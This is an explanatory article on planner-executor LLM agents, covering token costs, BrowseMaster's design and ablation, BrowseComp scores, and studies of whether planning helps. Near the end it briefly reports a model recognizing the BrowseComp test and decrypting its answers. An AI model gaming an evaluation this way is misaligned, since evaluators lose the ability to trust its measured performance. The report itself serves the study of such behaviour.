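# Planner and executor models in LLM agents: how task splitting and confidence-triggered retries affect performance and cost

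## What are planner and executor models, and why divide an agent's work between them?

A planner and an executor are two language models, or two uses of one model, that share the work of a software agent. The planner breaks a task into pieces and decides what to do next. The executor carries out each piece, usually with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and returns a result. Developers use this arrangement for web research, programming and other jobs that take many actions. Some of these agents also estimate how likely their final answer is to be right, and start again when the estimate is low.

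### The single-agent loop

A language model is a program that continues a given text. It works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Token boundaries can shift with the surrounding letters. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of "pipeline", which is one token, although "pipe" and "line" make two when processed separately. Providers charge by the token, and a token the model writes costs several times as much as one it reads. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, around 200,000 for many current models.

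On its own, a language model can only write text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools and a format for requesting them. In a tool call, the model writes a request in that format, such as a search query, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

An agent makes tool calls in a loop, and the usual form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In each cycle, called a step, the model writes a thought about what it needs, then an action, and then receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returned. In the paper's experiments with Wikipedia questions, the model's only actions were searching for a page, looking up a phrase on it, and finishing with an answer. A thought changes nothing outside the agent, but it joins the full record of thoughts, actions and observations that the model uses to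 choose each action.

### The price of a growing history

That last feature makes the loop expensive. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that commercial models retain nothing between calls, so the agent has to resend the entire record at every step.

Suppose that an agent starts from 1,000 tokens of instructions and that each step adds another 1,000. The first call reads 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the twentieth 20,000. Over the 20 calls the model reads

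1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens,

although the record at the last call is only 20,000 tokens long. With 40 steps the total comes to 820,000, nearly four times as much. In general, *n* calls that each add *t* tokens read *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, which for long runs is close to half of *t* times the square of *n*. Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, uses this sum to argue for managing context actively. Dadhich's company sells a service that does so, but the arithmetic is sound. Measured growth looks much the same. On one task in *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work out a location from images, the median input of Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth, and a median run consumed 649,000.

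Cost rises more slowly than the amount of text a model reads, because providers can cache the processed form of text the model has already read and charge less for reusing it. Zhang and Cao examined 153,951 calls from everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The typical call added about 1,400 characters to a context of roughly 100,000 tokens, and 94.1% of input tokens across all users came from a cache. An estimate that prices all input tokens equally will therefore overstate the savings from a design that shortens the record.

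A long record also seems to harm the agent's work well before the window is full. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models on three sets of search questions. Accuracy dropped sharply as the record grew, and long runs increasingly ended with no answer or with a wrong one that the model had described as uncertain. Hard questions also produce long runs, which could explain part of this pattern, but these endings were also common among failed runs on questions that the same model usually got right. Telling the model to keep searching made almost no difference. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the share of such endings went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

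The length of the record may not be the main reason agents fail on long tasks, however. If every step has to succeed and each does so with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r* to the power *H*. At 95% per step, 20 steps all succeed only 36% of the time, however short the record. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by giving nine models the same chains of operations with either the full history or a shortened one. Success fell faster with the shortened history. The exercises in this comparison were synthetic (tracking account balances, for instance), and most of the models were small or old by 2026. The shortened history also consisted of a running state plus the last few turns, which differs from a report on finished work. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that agents do better when they are shown less,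 as they are when a task is divided.

### One question, two models

An example question from *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), a guide by the agent software company LangChain, shows how the division works. A user requests the statistics of the quarterbacks of this year's two Super Bowl teams. Finding the statistics requires the players' names, and finding the names requires the teams, so the planner first has the executor find out which teams are playing. The executor runs its own loop of thoughts, searches and observations, and may have to search again if its first search returns last year's game. It then sends the planner the two team names, but not the pages they came from. The planner next has the executor find the two quarterbacks, then their statistics, and writes the answer.

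A subtask is a piece of work that the planner hands to the executor. An exchange is a subtask together with the executor's reply, so the example takes three exchanges, though the executor may need a dozen steps within them. (The term "interaction" means an exchange in the paper on BrowseMaster, a web-search agent with a planner and an executor, but a step in the paper on BrowseConf, a method for retrying searches.) An attempt is one complete run from the question to a final answer. A retry is another attempt at the same task after an earlier one looked inadequate. The trigger is the signal that starts a retry, such as low confidence or a failed software test. The planner and executor are a same-model pair if they use the same model and a mixed pair if they use different ones.

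If the planner divides the same 20 steps into four subtasks of five steps, the executor starts each subtask with a fresh record of 1,000 tokens. It reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens per subtask, or 60,000 in all. If the planner starts with its own 1,000 tokens and gains 500 with each exchange, its five calls read 10,000 tokens. The total is 70,000 tokens, a third of what the single agent read.

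Caching shrinks the pair's cost advantage. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the single agent's input costs as much as 39,000 full-price tokens and the pair's as much as 27,700, a saving of 29%. Even that saving assumes that the executor needs no extra steps to recover information the planner already had, and that its short reports omit nothing important.

Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, gives much the same rationale for its system of planners and workers. The planner never writes code, so its context does not fill with detail, and each worker can use its whole context for one narrow job because it never plans. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin suspects that this matters more than having many agents work in parallel, but reports no experiment that isolates the effect. The executor does most of the reading. Workers accounted for at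 least 69% of the tokens in every run that Lin describes. In the planner–executor teams tested in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the executor read roughly 200 times as many tokens as the planner wrote. Measuring only the planner's token use can therefore be misleading. In one *GeoGuesser Bench* design, a third model condenses the history for the planner, and the planner's token use fell by 57% to 61%, but that count leaves out the tokens of the other two models.

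### Static plans, replanning and planning on demand

A static plan is one that the planner writes once and never revises. This keeps the planner's cost low because it reads nothing during execution, but it also commits the agent to guesses. Xu and colleagues found plans that searched Wikipedia for a person and then extracted the person's age from the result, whether or not the result contained it. They also describe the task of putting a vase in a safe in a simulated room with 21 drawers, shelves and cabinets. A planner that cannot look around first has to list every place the vase might be.

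Replanning means that the planner revises or replaces the plan after seeing results. LangChain's version calls the planner again after the executor finishes, and the planner either answers the user or writes a follow-up plan. For example, if one of the Super Bowl teams has lost its usual quarterback to injury, an agent with a static plan may fetch the wrong player's statistics, whereas a planner that reads the executor's report can add a subtask to find the replacement. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, makes the same distinction, calling static planning proactive decomposition and replanning progressive decomposition.

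An agent can also have the executor try the whole question first and use the planner to divide it only if that attempt fails, as in the ADaPT method. The agent then skips planning on easy questions but makes a failed attempt before planning on hard ones.

The executor might not follow the plan, whichever scheme a developer picks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that general-purpose ReAct executors often failed to preserve the structure of the plans they received, especially when the plan had several levels.

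### Origins

The idea took shape in 2023, on models that are now obsolete. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3 to devise a plan and then carry it out, instead of using the standard instruction to think step by step. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. The method used one model with one prompt and no tools. A few weeks later, Xu and colleagues separated planning from execution in a system called ReWOO, which the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a representative starting point for this line of work. ReWOO's planner writes out every tool call in advance, using labels such as #E1 as placeholders for the results. A worker fills in the labels, and a third component, the solver, composes the answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, ReWOO used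 1,986 tokens per question against 9,795 for ReAct, both with GPT-3.5, and scored 42.4% against 40.8%. Confidence-based triggers are slightly older. In 2022, Yao and colleagues had a model answer each question several times without tools, and started the ReAct loop only if the most common answer won fewer than half the votes. Plan modes are now an ordinary feature of coding agents. Anthropic's *Ultraplan is no longer available* directs Claude Code users to its plan mode after the withdrawal of a more experimental planner, and Anthropic's *Available models* describes a setting that plans with Opus and switches to Sonnet to write the code.

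### Two promises and two ways to overspend

Advocates of dividing the work say it should improve accuracy and lower cost. Accuracy should improve because the planner has to work through the whole task and neither model has to process irrelevant details from the other's work. Cost should fall because the records are shorter and a cheaper model can be the executor. LangChain made both claims in 2024 and also said the division makes agents faster.

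Early industry reports conflict. Jiang and colleagues cite Anthropic's research system, in which several agents together scored 90.2% better than a single agent while using far more tokens, but also a warning from Cognition, another agent developer, that adding roles can multiply the cost without a matching gain. Xia and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they let a main agent hand work to sub-agents. Average accuracy over their three sets of questions rose from 54.4% to 64.9% for Qwen3.5, the stronger of two models. For GLM-4.7 it rose from 51.8% to 57.5%, still below the 60.2% the same model reached when the software only trimmed and summarized its record. At least part of the gain came from doing more work, since Qwen3.5 made 57.4 tool calls per BrowseComp question with sub-agents and 21.7 without them.

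The design can waste computation in two places. The first is planning. The planner has to read the task, write the subtasks and read every report, which is unnecessary when one search would answer the question. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports that hierarchical planning generally needed more model calls to divide and coordinate the task, although the average length of a call did not grow in proportion.

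The second is retrying. In the worked example, a divided attempt reads 70,000 tokens, so an agent that makes three attempts reads 210,000, the same number the undivided agent read in one attempt. Retries are worth the extra tokens only if they mainly follow attempts that failed. When the model's own stated confidence triggers the retries, this depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches its actual success rate.

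## How does BrowseMaster divide a web search between two models?

BrowseMaster combines a planner and an executor, and retries when confidence is low. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released it in August 2025. *BrowseMaster* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier search agents covered too little of the web because they looked at one page at a time, and that the raw text of each page interrupted their reasoning. BrowseMaster's executor writes programs that search many pages at once, and the system keeps raw pages away from the planner.

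### What BrowseComp tests

The main test of the system was BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 256k* describes it as having 1,266 questions about obscure, unchanging facts, with the evidence scattered across the open web. The answers are short, so a grader can easily compare them with a reference answer.

Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* reproduces a typical question, which is to find the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. Each clue fits too many publications to be a useful search query on its own, but the right title is fairly easy to check against the clues once it is found. This should help an agent that rates its own answers, since a right answer will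 usually pass checks that a wrong one fails.

### One run, from question to answer

BrowseMaster's planner is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. When it needs information, it writes a subtask between two markers. The software passes the subtask to the executor and inserts the reply into the planner's text between another pair of markers. The planner then continues reasoning. The number and order of subtasks aren't fixed in advance, so the planner can change its plan after every result.

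One of the runs Pang and colleagues print begins with a question about a video game that debuted on some platform in July of a year between 2004 and 2007. The game's creator was born in April of a year between 1970 and 1973 and made the first sketches between 2002 and 2005. One of its composers was born in June of a year between 1968 and 1971.

The planner starts with the creator's birthday, because a list of every game released in July between 2004 and 2007 could run to hundreds. Its first subtask is to find game creators born in April of the right years, and the executor returns a list that includes David Jaffe, Gregg Mayles and Randy Pitchford. The second subtask is to find games that debuted in those Julys and were made by people on the list, and the executor returns one title, *LocoRoco*. The planner notes that the game came out in July 2006 and that its creator, Tsutomu Kouno, was born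 on 22 April 1972. The last subtask is to check the two remaining clues, about the sketches and the composer. The planner treats the executor's reply as satisfying both and answers "LocoRoco".

The run takes three exchanges. The planner helps mainly by choosing where to start, since a list of people with the right birthday is much shorter than a list of games with the right release month.

### How the executor searches

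The executor searches by writing short Python programs. These run in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps code from doing damage outside it. The programs can call two tools. A search tool sends queries to Google and returns suggestions for related searches and previews of the matching pages. A page reader takes a link and a question, and extracts the parts of the page relevant to the question.

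A program can send dozens of queries, filter the results in a loop and print the matches. Only the printed text enters the executor's record. If 20 queries each return ten previews of 100 tokens, an agent that reads them all adds 20,000 tokens to its record, whereas a program that prints the five best adds 500.

Web pages vary so much in format that models often write faulty code for this kind of filtering. Pang and colleagues therefore supply three ready-made functions, which they call primitives:

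- `generate_keywords` takes a starting phrase and produces a set of search queries from it, including specialized ones such as queries restricted to Wikipedia.
- `batch_search` runs a whole list of queries in parallel and returns all the results together.
- `check_condition` takes the text of a page and a condition, and returns true if the text meets the condition. It returns false if the text fails the condition, and also if the text does not settle the matter.

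`check_condition` is strict about unclear cases, so a program that applies it to short previews can discard the right page because the preview omits the crucial detail. The function presumably uses a language model to judge a page against a condition in ordinary English, which would add to the cost of a search, but the paper does not identify the model or state whether the reported token counts include these calls.

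In one example, the executor has to find articles from 2014 to 2020 that mention a study by an economist and colleagues and give the average 2015 oil price as $49 a barrel. Its first program generates queries from this description, runs them and filters the results. Its second program opens the remaining links, up to five at a time, and uses the page reader to look for the study and the publication date. It then applies `check_condition` again to the fuller text and prints two links, one from MIT and one from the University of Chicago. After more searches, the executor returns a 2016 MIT article with its title, link and date.

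The second program in this example uses the list of results that the first one made. This would fail in many sandboxes, because they erase their memory after each program finishes. BrowseMaster's sandbox keeps variables and functions between programs, much as a Jupyter notebook does, but it isolates separate queries from each other. The executor can therefore store a long list of pages in the sandbox and work through it without copying it into its own record.

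BrowseMaster made an average of 12.11 tool calls per program, while WebThinker, an earlier search agent with openly available code, made one call at a time. Pang and colleagues report a maximum of 244.76 calls for BrowseMaster, which must be some kind of average because a count of calls would be a whole number.

### When the planner starts again

When the planner reaches a final answer, it also gives a confidence score. If the score is below a preset threshold, the planner clears its context and makes a new plan. This is a retry, which Pang and colleagues call "confidence-guided replanning". BrowseConf applies a similar trigger to a single agent.

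After the context is cleared, the new attempt avoids the cost of rereading the old record, and a wrong candidate from the first attempt cannot influence it. But the planner may lose useful findings, such as which candidates it has already ruled out. Steel.dev's leaderboard of BrowseComp scores provides some outside evidence in favour of clearing. It lists Qwen3.5 at 78.6% with a strategy that discards the whole context and at 69.0% with a simpler way of folding it. The entry does not mention confidence, so it is not evidence for or against using confidence to decide when to retry.

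The paper does not give the confidence threshold, the maximum number of attempts, or what information (if any) is kept between attempts. Anyone rebuilding BrowseMaster would need these details. The threshold matters most, because an agent with a very low one almost never retries and behaves like an ordinary planner–executor pair, while an agent with a very high one and no limit on attempts could keep searching long after it has found the right answer.

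The printed runs don't include confidence scores either, but one shows how hard it can be to choose a score. The question describes a museum that dates from 1910, took its current name in 1999, and lies 602 to 603.5 miles from an aquarium in Kentucky and 223.5 to 225 miles from one in Texas. The planner settles on the Fort Smith Museum of History in Arkansas. It calculates the distances from remembered coordinates, without having the executor run code, and gets about 601 and 226 miles, both just outside the stated ranges. The executor confirms the 1999 name change, and the planner accepts the answer. The misses could come from rough arithmetic, or they could mean that the museum or one of the aquariums is wrong. The planner has to account for that uncertainty in its score, which determines whether it searches again.

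### Results in 2025

Pang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the planner and DeepSeek-R1 as the executor. These are two versions of the same open-weight reasoning model, so BrowseMaster is barely a mixed pair. Because search calls were expensive, they tested it on a random sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. A separate model, xVerify-9B, graded the answers.

BrowseMaster answered 30.0% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 without any tools scored 2.0%, and WebSailor, the best of the other open-source agents compared, scored 12.0%. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5% in the paper's table, although the caption to the paper's opening figure describes BrowseMaster as surpassing rival deep research products.

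BrowseMaster's leads over commercial systems on other benchmarks were small. On BrowseComp-zh, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, it scored 46.5%, against 45.3% for the Chinese search company Metaso and 42.9% for OpenAI. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, it scored 68.0% against OpenAI's 67.4%. These results are best read as ties, because the standard error of BrowseMaster's score (roughly how much it would vary by chance with a different sample of questions) is about 3.5 points on BrowseComp-zh and 4.6 points on GAIA, where the test had only 103 questions. Its 18-point lead over WebSailor on BrowseComp is much too large to be due to chance, even though some of the rival scores come from other groups' papers rather than from runs on the same 200 questions.

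### What the planner adds

Pang and colleagues ran an ablation on BrowseMaster, removing parts of the system to measure how much performance dropped. They tested the executor with and without the planner, and with and without the three search functions. Without the functions, the executor still called its tools through simple code.

| | Without planner | With planner | Gain from planner |
|---|---|---|---|
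| **Without search functions** | 9.5% (19 of 200) | 11.0% (22 of 200) | 1.5 points |
| **With search functions** | 15.0% (30 of 200) | 30.0% (60 of 200) | 15.0 points |

The gain from the planner is ten times as large in the bottom row as in the top one. The gain in the top row is three extra questions, so it is worth checking how much of the pattern could be chance.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At 30% on 200 questions, this is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or 3.2 points. The other three scores have standard errors of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the planner's gain without the search functions, this is 3.0 points, twice the gain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 7.4, so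 the experiment cannot establish that the planner helped in this condition.

With the search functions, the standard error of the gain is 4.1 points and the interval runs from about 7 to 23 points. The planner, together with everything that comes with it, clearly helped here, although the true benefit could be half the measured one. The difference between the two gains is 13.5 points, with a standard error of 5.1 and an interval from 3.5 to 23.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. These calculations treat the four scores as independent. If all four versions answered the same 200 questions, as seems likely, the uncertainty about the differences is probably somewhat smaller.

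The gain from the search functions also depended on the planner. They added 5.5 points without it and 19 points with it. Adding the separate gains from the planner and the search functions to the executor's 9.5% would give 16.5%, little more than half the full system's actual score.

One plausible reason is that the planner depends on the executor's answers. Suppose a question takes three subtasks, all of which have to succeed. If the executor completes each subtask 48% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 11% of the time. If better search raises the rate for each subtask to 67%, the chain succeeds 30% of the time, nearly three times as often. This is only an illustration, because Pang and colleagues do not report how often subtasks succeeded, but other evidence suggests that search quality matters a great deal on these questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) replaced the live web with a fixed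 collection of documents so that researchers could change only the search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and 70.1% with a stronger search model, with which it also needed fewer searches.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Adding the planner to BrowseMaster both divides the work and introduces retries, because the planner scores the final answer and triggers any new attempt. Pang and colleagues don't test the planner without retries, so the 15-point gain could come from better subtasks, extra attempts, or both.

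The published scores do not rule out a large role for retries. The executor with search functions but no planner scored 15%. If it retried every wrong answer once, again with a 15% chance of success, it would solve roughly 1 − 0.85² = 27.75% of the questions, close to the full system's 30.0%, without dividing the task into subtasks. This estimate is generous for a single retry, because no real trigger catches every wrong answer and an agent that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. The same calculation for the executor without search functions gives 18.1%, far more than the 11.0% it reached with the planner, so retries certainly did not work this well in that condition. Perhaps they did not with search functions either.

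The planner also adds computation, and Pang and colleagues attribute its effect partly to this "increased computation". They present the system's ability to use more tokens and searches as a strength, and report that BrowseMaster beats other open-source agents that make a similar number of searches. That comparison is useful, but those agents use different models and tools, so it does not show how well BrowseMaster's executor would perform alone with as many tokens as the pair uses.

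A smaller complication is that the planner runs on the newer version of DeepSeek-R1. If the executor ran on the older version throughout, as the described set-up implies, the configurations with a planner also used a better model.

Three more runs would have resolved most of these questions: one with the planner but no retries, one with the executor and the retry rule but no planner, and one with the executor alone, on the newer model, running until it had used as many tokens as the full system. Without them, the ablation shows only that planning, retries and extra computation together doubled the score of an executor that could already search well and did little for one that could not.

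### BrowseComp scores since then

A score of 30% was a record for open-source agents in August 2025, but it is now far behind. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 77.9% by December 2025. As of late October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra leads with 92.2%, using four agents coordinated in parallel. GPT-6 Astra follows with 91.5% as a single agent, then the open-weight Kimi K3 with 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 90.8%.

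The leaderboard ranks Claude Mythos 5 by its single-agent score of 88.0%, but the model reached 93.3% with several agents, higher than any score in the main ranking. R&D World (2026) reports both figures in a table drawn from Anthropic's published results, along with a rise from 84.3% to 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Coordinating several agents can therefore raise scores that are already high. However, these systems may not divide their work the way BrowseMaster does, and the scores do not measure how much computation the additional agents used.

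Most of the progress since BrowseMaster has come from better models. Wizwand's *Agentic Search on BrowseComp*, another collection of scores, lists DeepSeek-V3.1 at 30%, the same score as BrowseMaster, and its successor DeepSeek-V3.2 at 67.6%. The problem that BrowseMaster's division of labour was meant to solve may also have become less serious. According to Steel.dev, Kimi K3 scores 90.4% when it keeps its entire record in a million-token window and only 0.8 points more when software condenses the record along the way, so a long, cluttered record does this model little harm on this benchmark.

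AREX-2, a research agent that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in September 2026, still uses self-rated confidence in its BrowseComp runs. It scores 84.0% with a model of only 27 billion parameters, but it can take up to 1,500 turns per question, so a run can still be expensive.

All of these scores need some caution. Developers use different tools and token budgets, and Steel.dev warns that results from different set-ups are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that some answers have also leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

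BrowseComp is also becoming less useful for distinguishing the best systems. The agentic search section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results on two other benchmarks but not on BrowseComp. A planner doubled the score of an executor that scored 15% alone, but no planner could do the same for a system at 90%, which can gain at most ten points.

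## Does splitting a task make an agent more accurate?

BrowseMaster combined its planner with retries and extra computation, so it is unclear how much of its 15-point gain came from splitting the task. Most of the 2026 studies that examined the split more directly found little or no gain from giving an agent a plan, but one found large gains when software made the executor follow the plan.

### What the arithmetic allows

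Splitting a task does not by itself make an agent more accurate. If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time, all 20 succeed 36% of the time. Splitting the task into four subtasks of five steps leaves that figure unchanged, because each subtask succeeds 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of the time and all four succeed 0.774⁴ = 36% of the time.

Splitting a task might raise the success rate of each step, if shorter and cleaner records lead to fewer mistakes. If that rate rose from 95% to 97%, the whole task would succeed 54% of the time.

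Splitting a task might also catch errors early. Suppose the planner recognizes every failed subtask and has the executor retry it once. Each subtask then succeeds 1 − 0.226² = 94.9% of the time, and all four succeed 81% of the time. An undivided agent that repeats the whole task once after a failure succeeds only 59% of the time and takes about 13 extra steps on average, compared with fewer than five for the planner and executor.

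Splitting a task can also introduce planning and reporting errors. Let *q* be the probability that the plan is right, *h* the probability that a report contains everything the planner needs, and *r* the success rate of a step. With four subtasks and no repeats, the task succeeds with probability *q* × *h*⁴ × *r*²⁰. If *q* is 90% and *h* is 95%, the first two factors multiply the success rate by 0.73. The improved executor's success rate then drops from 54% to 40%, and *r* has to reach about 96.5% before the pair does better than the single agent. The 81% success rate with repeats drops to 59%, the same as the single agent achieved by trying twice.

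These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue. If half of the subtask failures have a lasting cause, such as a page that the executor's tools cannot open, retrying doesn't fix those failures. The 81% then falls to 58%, even with a perfect plan and perfect reports. A wrong plan is worse, because the executor can correctly complete the wrong subtask on every attempt.

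The sums also underestimate the single agent's accuracy, because they assume that any failed step makes the final answer wrong. An agent whose first search finds nothing can search again with different words. An agent given the whole question can also use it to check whether a result makes sense, while an executor given only its subtask has less information to check against.

### When the plan is wrong

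One question in MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions chain several facts together, asks who was the son of the Italian navigator who, sailing for England, explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) shows the plan a small model wrote for this question and the plan's outcome.

The first subtask was to find where Esparza was born, and the executor correctly returned Guadalajara, Mexico. The second subtask was muddled. It was to find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region, and the executor returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third was to find who explored the east coast of "the region" in the second result, although that result was a person. The executor returned James Cook. It then searched on the fourth subtask until its budget ran out.

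Automatic checks approved all three answers because each was the right type (a place or a person) and appeared in a paragraph the executor had retrieved. The error was in how the plan connected the subtasks, which the system did not check.

This run comes from a pilot study that used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, for every role. Among agent versions with automatic checks, 1 of the 12 runs that executed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 that treated the question as a single task. The planned runs also took more steps, averaging 15.6 compared with 10.9.

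The step limit caused part of the damage. Four subtasks within a 12-step budget get three steps each, which is just enough to search, read a paragraph and finish. If the first search fails, the executor has no steps left for a second one. An agent without a plan can use more steps on whichever part of the question turns out to be hard. A larger budget would ease this problem but would not fix the muddled plan above.

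These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The pilot used only five questions, and the model ran without randomness, so for two of the versions the second pass repeated the first. A third version added five more unplanned runs because a judge rejected every plan it wrote, and their outcomes matched those of the ordinary unplanned version. The 12 successes in 15 unplanned runs are therefore close to four successes in five, counted three times. The planned runs succeeded at best about one time in five. The single success in ten planned runs of the main version is odd, since exact repeats should give an even number. If plans made no difference, a gap of four to one with five questions on each side would arise by chance about one time in five.

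Without the automatic checks, the small model answered nothing, with or without a planner. In informal runs on larger models, however, the planner did help the unchecked agent. Afoud and Wu tentatively suggest that a plan mainly makes an erratic agent act more systematically, and that simple checks and a rule against repeating the same action do this more cheaply. If so, plans should help less as models become more systematic on their own.

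### Plans for short questions

Results from stronger models fit that prediction, at least on short problems. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tested ten models on 1,319 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 1,221 commonsense questions from CSQA, and 100 harder mathematics problems from MATH. Each model answered directly, then with a plan in the fixed format that CrewAI (a toolkit for building agents) requires, and then with a plan in free text. The same model wrote the plan and the answer, and no model revised its plan.

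Using a plan rarely made the three strongest models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, more accurate than answering directly. Across the three sets of questions and two kinds of plan, there were 18 comparisons. Accuracy rose in two, by 0.2 points each, stayed the same in four and fell in 12, by at most 3.8 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 95% on the MATH problems whether it answered directly or used either kind of plan.

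CrewAI's plans multiplied the running time by 2.5 to 4.0 for the two GPT-5.6 models and by 9.2 to 15 for Claude Opus 5, which writes longer plans. Free-text plans took much less time, with runs lasting 0.8 to 1.6 times as long as direct runs for the GPT-5.6 models and 2.3 to 2.7 times as long for Opus. The effect on token costs could be larger or smaller than the effect on time.

Splitting a task could raise or lower accuracy more for weaker models than for stronger ones. A free-text plan raised Qwen-7B from 13.0% to 28.7% on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 8B from 25% to 37% on MATH. But CrewAI's format cut Qwen-7B's score on CSQA from 69.9% to 37.6%, largely because 41% of the model's outputs broke the format's rules.

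Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy that models below the frontier lost with CrewAI's plans to such formatting failures. But GPT-4.1 never broke the format, and its GSM8K score still fell from 94.2% to 80.7% with CrewAI's plan and to 78.2% with a free-text one. The plan itself, or its place in the prompt, lowered its accuracy.

None of these problems requires a long series of tool calls, and the best models were already scoring near the maximum. The experiment is a good reason not to plan by default, but it cannot show whether a plan helps an agent through 40 steps of web browsing.

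### Tasks that unplanned agents never solved

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested plans only on tasks that every agent had failed without one. The tasks came from a set of 381 in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use realistic copies of websites such as a shop, a map and a code repository. Five models each attempted every task five times without a separate planner. All 25 runs succeeded on 14 tasks, all 25 failed on 158, and the other 209 had mixed results.

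PlanAhead, a planner–executor system with static plans, then attempted the 158 hard tasks. Its planner gets the goal and a screenshot of the first page, and its executor has up to 30 actions to carry out the plan. The plan takes one of four forms: a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of conditions that the finished task must meet, pseudocode with loops and branches, or a narrative paragraph. All nine planner–executor pairings of GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen 2.5-VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted each task five times with each plan format.

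Depending on the combination, the agents solved 4 to 17 of the hard tasks (2.5% to 10.7%) at least once. Together they solved 45. Individual runs succeeded less often, between 1.0% and 5.6% of the time.

Zambrano and colleagues also ran a single agent that wrote a new list of subgoals at every step. The table compares this agent with two of the static formats, using runs where one model was both planner and executor. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs, and the second is the share of all runs that succeeded.

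| Model in both roles | Replanning at every step | Static list of subgoals | Static narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.1% / 2.1% | 5.1% / 2.1% | 5.1% / 3.8% |
| **Qwen 2.5-VL 72B** | 5.1% / 2.8% | 2.5% / 2.1% | 3.8% / 2.4% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 9.5% / 3.7% | 5.7% / 3.0% | 7.6% / 5.6% |

An ordinary static list never beat replanning on either measure. Narrative plans had a higher success rate per run than replanning for two of the three models, because their successes were more repeatable. The gap was 1.7 points for GPT-4.1-mini, or about two standard errors, and 1.9 points for Gemini, which is less than two. The published standard errors are also too small. They are about what 790 independent runs would give, but the runs were five attempts at each of 158 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Narrative was also one of four formats that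 could have come out ahead, which raises the odds that one would do so by chance.

The replanning agent sometimes lost track of which steps it had completed. When it had to cut a product's price by 10%, it entered the correct price but, instead of saving it, kept cutting the price again until it ran out of steps. On another task, it recorded that it had clicked a map's "Go" button when it hadn't, then waited for directions until the run ended. An executor with a fixed plan doesn't have to keep the plan up to date, which may explain some of the repeatability. But the replanning agent also had no separate planner, so the comparison changes two things at once.

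#### Could more attempts explain the gain?

Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with every success on the hard tasks because no unplanned run had solved any of them. But they didn't give the unplanned agents more runs on those tasks, even though repeated runs without planning had already reduced the number of unsolved tasks from 188 after one run per model to 158 after five. They acknowledge in the appendix that further runs could reduce it again.

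Suppose a task has a 1% chance of success on any attempt, with or without a plan. There is a 78% chance that all 25 unplanned attempts fail, which puts the task in the hard set. The static-plan agents then make 180 attempts at it (nine pairings, four formats, five runs), and there is an 84% chance that at least one succeeds. The task would then appear to have been solved because of planning, even though planning made no difference. The total of 45 solved tasks is therefore weak evidence that planning helps.

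The results for individual combinations are stronger evidence that some plans let agents solve tasks they otherwise could not. If an agent had a 1% chance of solving each task, five more attempts at each would solve about 5% of them, which is within the reported range, but nearly all of those would be solved in only one of the five runs, or 20%. Agents given plans succeeded in 30% to 85% of runs on the tasks they solved at least once.

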